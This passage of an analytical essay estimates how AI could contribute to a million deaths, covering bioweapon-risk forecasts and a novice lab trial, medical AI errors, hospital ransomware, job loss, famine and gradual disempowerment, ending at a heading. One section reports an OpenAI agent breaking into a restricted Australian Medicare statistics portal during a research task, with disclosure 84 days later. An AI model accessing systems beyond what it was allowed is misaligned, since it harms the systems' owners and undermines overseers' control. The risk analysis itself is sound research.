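The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if governments and companies adopted two kinds of safeguard. Developers would have to keep the most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and companies that make genetic material to order would have to check their customers and orders. These checks restrict access to materials, so they would help even if an attacker already had all the knowledge. The 0.4% estimate depends on both safeguards being in place, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still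 lists a centralised screening system as something for the United States to build.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the Institute's later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The participants were different, and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the answer. Perhaps experts saw the test as a weaker sign of danger once a model had passed it, or perhaps these participants were less worried. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the current forecast.

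| Survey and assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 2025 study, no assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later survey, before the laboratory trial's results | 0.3% |
| Later survey, after the results | 0.2% |

Parry and colleagues explain that "human-caused" includes accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so deliberate attacks are only part of the risk. The participants also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 0.005% or less and a quarter giving 1% or more.

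*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports median forecasts from the 2022 tournament of 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists in biological risk for a global catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* now also has AI models forecast biological and other catastrophic risks every week, with a short rationale for each number. The rationales could at least record which pathway each forecast is based on.

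### A trial of AI help for beginners

The nonprofit Active Site tested the practical stage directly in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from three leading developers, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone and without instructions on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The developers' filters against dangerous questions were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the results.

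Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. On one of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

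Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hardly anyone had expected this result. In Parry and colleagues' study, the median forecaster predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 16% and 8%. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners because they already know how to do it, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be partly chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the yearly risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

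Most of them changed their minds little, presumably because the trial covered only one stage. The laboratory was fully equipped and the participants had no need to hide, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But an attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks, and would probably be more determined than a student volunteer. A co-author of the trial, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), adds that the trial may have underestimated what AI can do because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. About 40% never showed the AI a picture of their work.

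### Evidence from newer models

In November 2026, when the models in the trial were more than a year old, researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notes to find out why AI had helped so little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrate on a task whose first step, planning, can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, but the notes showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, which had looked like a failure of practical skill.

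The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56). The 41% could be too high, since people who found a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The older models also handled poorly written questions badly, and beginners tend to ask such questions.

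*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done on a computer. This result contrasts with the Active Site trial, as we would expect if AI helps much more with knowledge than with practical work.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave newer models records from real drug and genetics research and asked them to decide what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' actual decisions. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test was small, with 20 tasks that each model attempted once, and choosing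 a new direction for research is harder than following a known procedure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a reason to be cautious about high scores on other tests, since those built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

### Is practical skill still a barrier?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a lack of instructions has never been the main obstacle. Much of what scientists know is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and can't be fully put into words. Some of it is held by teams and is lost when they break up. When the Soviet Union moved production of one biological weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received samples and detailed instructions but took five years to make it work. They needed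 on-site help from the people who had designed it, then three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. A beginner using AI would also struggle to notice when its advice was wrong, as many in the Active Site trial did.

The Soviet case is good evidence about industrial production, but the plant had to make a large quantity because the disease doesn't normally spread from person to person. A contagious disease would require much less production because infected people would spread it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's broader point still applies, because an attacker has to complete every stage and secrecy makes it harder to learn from others.

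Several researchers think this barrier is weaker than it looks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. Basic techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, pointing to a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemistry to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on making a virus. But Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask, and the trial's participants often got wrong advice from newer models.

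The trial supports part of each position. Over half the participants in both groups learned one core task within eight weeks, as Jia and colleagues would expect, but only about 6% completed all three. The disagreement is mostly about the cause of that drop. Better models will remove it if the main cause was bad advice, but better advice will help much less if the main cause was a lack of experience.

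An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third group that works without AI but has correct written instructions from an expert. If this group also failed at harmless versions of the tasks, the barrier would be a lack of practical skill. If most of its members succeeded, the barrier would be a lack of good advice, and AI that gives equally good advice should help about as much.

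Repeating the original trial with current models would help too, and METR's author wants such trials about every six months. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said their median estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would probably detect a jump from 5% to 25%, but reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require more than 400 people in each group.

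Trials with beginners could also miss the people who matter most. Someone with several years of training may already have the practical skill and need only the expert judgement that beginners can't use. METR's author therefore calls for trials with teams of experts, though experts are harder to recruit and the research would need stricter oversight. No laboratory trial can measure intent, or how often suppliers turn away a suspicious customer. Independent audits of suppliers could provide evidence about access to the materials an attacker would still need, even with perfect instruction from AI.

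## Errors and breakdowns in medical care

*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* estimates that errors, miscommunication and infections caught during care already kill more than 100,000 people a year in the United States. At that rate, more than a million people die this way every ten years, but hardly anyone calls it a catastrophe because the deaths are spread across thousands of hospitals. AI could add to these deaths through wrong advice, through a fault in a model that many hospitals share, or by helping attackers shut hospitals down.

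### Wrong advice to patients and doctors

Suppose a man with asthma asks a chatbot about his worsening breathing. It tells him to see a doctor in a day or two, he stays at home, and he dies before anyone treats him. He would probably have survived if he had called an ambulance anyway when he felt worse, or if a relative had insisted on it.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of the first step. Researchers gave ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, 60 written cases in 16 versions each. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than a panel of three physicians did. The result sounds alarming because OpenAI had reported about 40 million daily users.

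However, this figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about only four cases, covering two conditions (asthma and a complication of diabetes), as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same four cases to six other models, which underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original multiple-choice format and in 50% of free-form answers. But every free-form answer counted as too slow still told the patient to get care the same day. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it may still be worse than these models. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

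People also use chatbots less skilfully than researchers do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either one of three older models or any source they liked. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the other group. The scenarios were invented, so the study could not measure deaths. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, found no direct evidence of how often wrong AI advice leads to hospitalisation or death.

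A doctor who asks a model for advice has the training to reject it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for help. Following a model's advice without checking it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since a doctor may notice a dangerous prescription on the screen but has no reminder to look for a missing test.

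The experts in the Delphi study rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI, according to MIT, and an experiment supports that concern. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the AI's reasoning didn't protect them much.

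Clinicians also miss AI errors in ordinary practice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics where staff used an AI assistant. The assistant gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the advice appeared in the final notes. We can't count the 67 as injuries, because the patients could have refused the treatment, recovered anyway or come back for better care.

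### One faulty model in many hospitals

A doctor's mistake usually affects only that doctor's patients. If thousands of hospitals use the same model to flag early signs of sepsis, and an update makes it miss some cases, patients in all those hospitals get antibiotics too late, and some die. Hospitals often discover a problem by comparing their death rates with those of other hospitals, but that comparison won't reveal a fault the other hospitals share.

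Local testing before each update could catch the fault, and so could doctors who still examine patients the model hasn't flagged. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe cases in which such checks came late or were too narrow. One algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Another, which the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, gave more false alarms over time.

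In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 489 reports of problems, including 30 injuries and one death, for 691 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The true toll could be much higher, because more than 95% of the safety events that doctors write down in medical records never reach the official reports, according to the paper on detecting such events. Only three of the devices came with data on patient outcomes. Only two of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* had planned in advance to monitor patients for harm.

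Faults can also last a long time. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. A quarter of those recalls came after about three years or more. Many of the faults were minor, and some may have appeared only after an update, so 458 days is only a rough guide to how long a dangerous fault might last.

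The painkiller Vioxx shows how many people a small added risk can kill. Merck began selling it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events a year per 100 people taking it, compared with 0.78 per 100 taking a placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra case every three years, too few to notice. David Graham, a drug-safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

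In 2000, an earlier trial had found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart. People could explain away an early sign of a faulty AI model just as easily, for example by blaming a change in the kind of patients a hospital admits. Unlike drugs, AI models change often because developers update them. An update may remove a fault before anyone notices it, or introduce a new one.

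### How many errors it would take to kill a million people

We can estimate the toll from wrong advice or a shared fault by multiplying three numbers:

deaths a year = AI-guided decisions × rate of uncaught serious errors × chance that such an error is fatal

If each of ChatGPT Health's 40 million daily users asked one question a day, that would be about 15 billion questions a year, though most wouldn't concern anything that could kill the user. The error rates in the table are invented for illustration.

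| AI-guided decisions a year | Uncaught serious errors | Fatal errors | Deaths a year | Time to one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 years |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 years |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 500,000 | 2 years |
| 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 1 year |

In the last row, a million deaths in one year would require 100 million serious errors, and it is hard to believe nobody would notice. The second row is more plausible, because 100,000 extra deaths a year would add only about one in 600 to the roughly 60 million worldwide, well within normal year-to-year variation. But a single fault would have to go uncorrected for a decade, twice as long as Vioxx was on sale. A series of different errors could more easily continue that long, since fixing one wouldn't stop the others.

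If the deaths were all from one disease or in one country, they would be much easier to detect. An extra 100,000 deaths a year in the United States alone would raise the national total by about 3%.

### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

The formula gives gross deaths, meaning all deaths caused by AI errors, without subtracting the deaths AI prevents. If AI caused 10,000 deaths a year and prevented 15,000, after 100 years it would have caused a million deaths, but total deaths would be half a million lower than without it.

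The potential benefit is large. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran in the same Kenyan clinics. Better decisions might have saved some of them. In the earlier review of 1,469 visits, the AI assistant completely removed an existing risk from the clinician's notes in 118 visits, while its harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that the assistant would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

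Fewer errors didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 people, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the AI assistant and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Six patients died, and reviewers found no link between the AI and any of the deaths.

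That is reassuring about frequent harm but provides very little evidence about rare fatal errors. At the rate in the first two rows of the table, one death caused by AI per 100,000 decisions, the trial would have had roughly a 5% chance of including even one such death among the approximately 4,700 patients in its AI group. According to the medical news service epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting a rare harm could take far more.

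Good average results can also hide a fault that someone should fix. A hospital deciding whether to use AI should compare deaths with and without it. But once the hospital has a model that misses sepsis, it should compare that model with a repaired version, because the lives the model saves elsewhere don't justify leaving the fault in place.

### Attacks that shut hospitals down

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment. Staff may lose access to patients' records, scans and monitoring equipment, so they can miss an allergy or notice too late that a patient is getting worse. Hospitals limit the damage by working on paper, restoring backups and sending ambulances elsewhere.

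*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 attacks that hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers used records from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients discharged in the five weeks before it. They then made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that hadn't been attacked, to remove the effect of other changes.

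The death rate among patients already in the attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7%, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The rise was 36.0% when the comparison group was hospitals attacked later. The abstract of the published version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives 34% to 38%. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients may have died only slightly earlier than they otherwise would have.

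A large percentage increase in the death rate causes few deaths if it affects few patients. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes an estimate that ransomware attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years. Attackers hit about 4% of US hospitals in that time. If they had hit every hospital with the same effect, the toll would have been about 25 times as high, between 1,000 and 1,700 deaths.

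Attacking all the hospitals at once would be deadlier, because patients would have nowhere else to go. In the real attacks, nearby hospitals took most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. But a study of one attack in 2021 found that the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good condition at nearby hospitals fell from 40.0% to 4.5%, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed*. Rural patients have fewer alternatives even when only one hospital closes. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest working hospital was four to seven times as far away for them as for urban patients.

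Even so, to kill a million people, a simultaneous attack would have to be about 600 to 950 times as deadly as the estimate for all US hospitals. Patient numbers in the attacked hospitals recovered within about three weeks. AI agents could make attacks much more common, but to approach a million deaths they would also have to disable a large share of the world's hospitals for months, and nobody has shown how they could.

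### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The Australian government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

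This was a serious intrusion, but it had no evident way of killing anyone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Doctors don't use a statistics portal to choose a drug or a dose. To kill patients, the agent would have had to change or disable something their treatment depended on.

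OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. That delay is more worrying than the files involved. If an agent had altered the allergy records in a hospital's prescribing system and nobody had noticed for 84 days, patients could have died, although nurses and pharmacists who ask about allergies before giving a drug would have caught some of the changes. Hospitals could measure what share of such errors their staff catch by planting some in a training copy of their records.

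## Job loss, lost income and famine

When AI replaces workers, they lose their wages, and whether anyone dies depends mainly on what replaces that income. Chin's flowchart traces a sequence from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, though something could break the sequence at every step. A financial crash could also start it, because companies that can't borrow dismiss staff, while governments collect less tax to pay for benefits.

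| Step | What could break it |
|---|---|
| People lose their work | New jobs, or shorter hours for everyone |
| Their income falls | Unemployment benefits, a basic income, savings, family |
| They can't get food, heating or medicine | Food aid, public health care, price controls |
| They fall ill or starve | Emergency relief and treatment |

Chin expects most of the protection to come from the later steps, since people want the AI capabilities that start the sequence.

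### Death rates among people who lose their jobs

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer for years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early and mid-1980s. In the year after losing their jobs, these men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who kept theirs. The increase shrank with time but was still 10% to 15% after 20 years. If the higher risk lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

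Firms may dismiss their least healthy workers first, which would raise the death rate among dismissed workers even if job loss harmed no one. To address this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and got consistent results. The dismissed men's long-run earnings fell by 15% to 20%. Given the usual relationship between earnings and mortality, that fall could account for half to three quarters of the long-run rise in deaths. Benefits that replaced the lost pay might therefore prevent many of the deaths, although the correlation between earnings and mortality doesn't prove that lower pay causes them.

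European studies disagree on whether job loss raises mortality. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found men died at a higher rate for up to four years after their workplace closed, and a Finnish study that found no effect. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that a firm's closure raised older male workers' chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. Europeans often have universal health insurance and usually lose less income than Americans do, but the Swedish and Dutch studies suggest that this doesn't remove the danger entirely.

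The Pennsylvania figures allow a rough estimate of deaths from mass automation. Suppose that AI puts 100 million people out of work, and that 4 in 1,000 of them would normally die in a year. If their death rate rose by 50% to 100%, there would be 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths in the first year. If the increase then dropped straight to 10% to 15%, there would be another 40,000 to 60,000 a year, and the total would reach a million after 11 to 21 years. It would take less time than that, because the effect fades gradually and death rates increase with age. But the estimate assumes that everyone would react like men who lost secure jobs in a severe recession, and Sullivan and von Wachter warn that their results may overstate the average effect of losing a job.

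### Why recessions can lower the death rate

Even if losing a job is dangerous, a recession doesn't necessarily raise a country's death rate. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found that the Great Recession of 2007–2009 reduced mortality in the United States. The researchers also asked more than 300 experts what effect the recession had. Half predicted that it had increased mortality, and only 27% predicted a decrease.

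They compared areas where unemployment rose a lot with areas where it rose less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, an area's death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a death rate 2.3% lower for at least ten years. The United States had about 2.4 million deaths a year at the time, so this amounts to roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year.

This result is compatible with the one from Pennsylvania. About three quarters of the people whose deaths the recession prevented or delayed were 65 or older, and most people of that age had no job to lose. They seem to have benefited from the slowdown, particularly from cleaner air. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that the fall in pollution explains at least a fifth of the reduction in deaths and possibly all of it.

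A larger crisis might have a different effect. Because the study compares areas, it can't detect harm that affected the whole country equally, such as the effects of the stock market crash. *Economic Conditions and Mortality* (Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney, 2016) used 200 years of data from 32 countries. According to Finkelstein and colleagues' summary, it concluded that mortality is lower in small recessions and higher in large ones. Ruhm found no consistent pattern in economic crises within individual US states.

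The Great Recession is also little comfort because its benefits came from people producing less, whereas automation could put people out of work while production grows. Factories, power stations and trucks would then pollute as much as before or more, so people would lose their incomes without getting cleaner air.

### Russia after the Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the strongest precedent for an economic upheaval that kills millions. Russia's death rate rose from 11 per 1,000 people in 1990 to nearly 15.5 in 1994, according to *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012). With a population of about 148 million, Russia was having some 670,000 more deaths a year by 1994, a rate that would reach a million in 18 months. The increase was largest among working-age men, who died mainly of heart attacks, strokes,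 alcohol poisoning, accidents and violence rather than hunger.

Estimates of the total differ widely. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites 7 million premature deaths across the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 1995, including 4 million in Russia. UNICEF estimates 3.26 million for Eastern Europe over the whole decade. If Russia's death rate rose steadily until 1994 and then stayed level for a year, about 2.3 million more people would have died by the end of 1995 than at the 1990 rate. The figure of 4 million is therefore probably based on the assumption that, without the crisis, fewer people would have died each year than in 1990.

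Some researchers blame the speed of privatisation. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) made this case by comparing countries, but Earle and Gehlbach found that the correlation disappeared under reasonable changes to the method, such as allowing a short delay before a policy takes effect. Azarova and colleagues then compared ten Russian towns where the state had privatised the main employer quickly with ten similar towns where it had done so slowly. Working-age men in the fast-privatised towns had a 13% higher death rate, with a range of 1% to 26%. The big Soviet employers had also provided housing, health care, meals and child care. These benefits often ended with privatisation, and local governments couldn't afford proper replacements.

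Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute Russia's mortality crisis to vodka. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev's government began a campaign that cut alcohol production, raised prices and punished public drunkenness. The researchers estimate that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year while it lasted. When it ended, many of the heavy drinkers it had kept alive died. The regions that drank most before the campaign had the largest fall in deaths during it and the largest rise afterwards. Russia's death rate had also been climbing since 1960, and after 1994 it largely returned to that trend. The crisis looks much smaller when measured against the trend.

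In *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) reran this analysis and found that the result depended on the Russian Far East. They found no evidence for it in the rest of the country, which has about 80% of the population. They also point to Hungary, which had no such campaign. Its death rate at ages 35 to 39 was still 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988. Bhattacharya and colleagues had used Hungary as evidence for the opposite view, because its death rates followed a very different course from Russia's.

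Both teams agree that heavy drinking was the immediate cause of many of the deaths, but they disagree about why people drank more. The speed of privatisation can't be the whole explanation, since a 13% difference between towns is much smaller than the 40% national rise.

The Russian crisis is good evidence that an upheaval can kill a million people within a few years without a war or a famine. But Russians lost their political system, savings, economic security and many public services at almost the same time. If AI caused job losses in a country whose government still worked, the effects would probably be more like those of the job losses in Pennsylvania.

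### Starving while there is food

Hunger can kill much faster than stress or drink. In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) argued that famines often happen without any significant fall in the amount of food per person. People starve because they lose what Sen calls their entitlement to food, meaning the legal ways they can get it, such as growing it, buying it with their wages or receiving it from the state.

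Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. Osmani, who assessed Sen's work, explains that Sen attributed the famine to wartime spending rather than a shortage of food. The spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the pay of farm labourers. Suppose a labourer's weekly wage buys 10 kilos of rice and the family needs 5. If the price quadruples and the wage stays the same, it buys 2.5 kilos, even if the market has as much rice as before. Some historians think crop disease had reduced the harvest more than the official figures suggest, so the shortage may have been worse than Sen believed, but his general point doesn't depend on that one case.

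The theory partly applies to mass automation. A worker with no wages and no benefits can starve even when there is plenty of food nearby, and *Sen (1981): Poverty and Famines*, a summary of Sen's book, lists unemployment among the ways people lose their entitlement. Prices are harder to predict. AI might make food cheaper to grow, and a few people who became extremely rich wouldn't eat much more than before. For food prices to rise as they did in Bengal, something else would have to compete for the land, water or energy that farmers use.

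A rich government could also afford to replace the lost entitlement. At $2 a day each, basic food for 100 million people costs $73 billion a year, or about 1% of what the US federal government spends. A poorer country might be unable to pay. If its people earn their living by selling services abroad and AI takes over that work, their wages and the government's tax revenue disappear together, while the profits go to companies in other countries. A famine of the kind Sen described seems most likely to kill a million people in such a country, if foreign aid doesn't arrive.

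Governments know how to prevent this kind of famine. Dreze and Sen describe programmes that gave people an income, and traders then responded to the new demand. States also distributed food themselves, partly to stop traders from colluding. Public pressure influenced when and how governments acted. Watts (1991) argues in *Entitlements or Empowerment?* that we can't understand entitlements without asking who has the power to distribute them. If AI weakened the public's influence over governments, it would also weaken one of the main protections against famine.

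### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could do this. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US national income goes to workers as pay, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the police, a government would have much less to lose by ignoring people, even if they could still vote.

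This could happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that hands decisions to AI may beat competitors that don't, and states are under similar pressure from their rivals. Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing them out, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

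Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off and may even get richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains for human necessities because people have so little to spend. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights.

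### From losing power to losing lives

Relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, but it needn't kill anyone. To get from there to mass deaths, several more things have to be true:

- People have almost no income from work, and too little property to live on.
- Governments can't support them from what AI produces, or choose not to.
- People can't feed one another, because they have lost the land, water or energy to do it.
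- They can't force a change by voting, striking or rebelling, and nobody else helps them.

Oil states are a partial test of the second condition. Qatar's citizens have little say in how the country is run, but people there live to about 80. Equatorial Guinea is also an oil producer with an unaccountable government, and life expectancy there is in the low sixties. A government that doesn't need its people may neglect them or look after them. But both governments still need people as soldiers and police, so these cases don't show what would happen if a government didn't need them even for that.

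Without the third condition, an unemployed farmer could still sell bread to an unemployed nurse, even if AI companies lost interest in human customers. People would starve only if they also lost access to what they need to produce food, so competition for land and energy matters. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, landowners replace crops with solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they don't understand. But farmers feed cattle because cattle are worth money, and on the paper's premises people would no longer be worth much to the economy.

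Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by Critch, who gave a 50% chance, in addition to other AI risks, that humanity will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to extinction. Of those 50 percentage points, he put 40 on a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as causes. An economy of machines wouldn't need breathable air or clean rivers, so pollution is at least a coherent cause of death. In the quoted passage, Critch doesn't explain why people would fail to stop the pollution while they still could.

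Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to the whole theory. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička finds no feedback in the other direction, such as people organising, fighting back or changing their minds about AI. Their theory has a partial answer: companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they start. This is more convincing for a late stage than an early one, because people will still run the police, the courts and the elections when the first large groups lose their jobs.

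Resistance could itself cost lives. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Some civil wars have killed more than a million people, but only where armed groups kept fighting for years. A plausible account has to explain how unemployment would lead to such a war, and Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely that is.

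### Deaths without a single event

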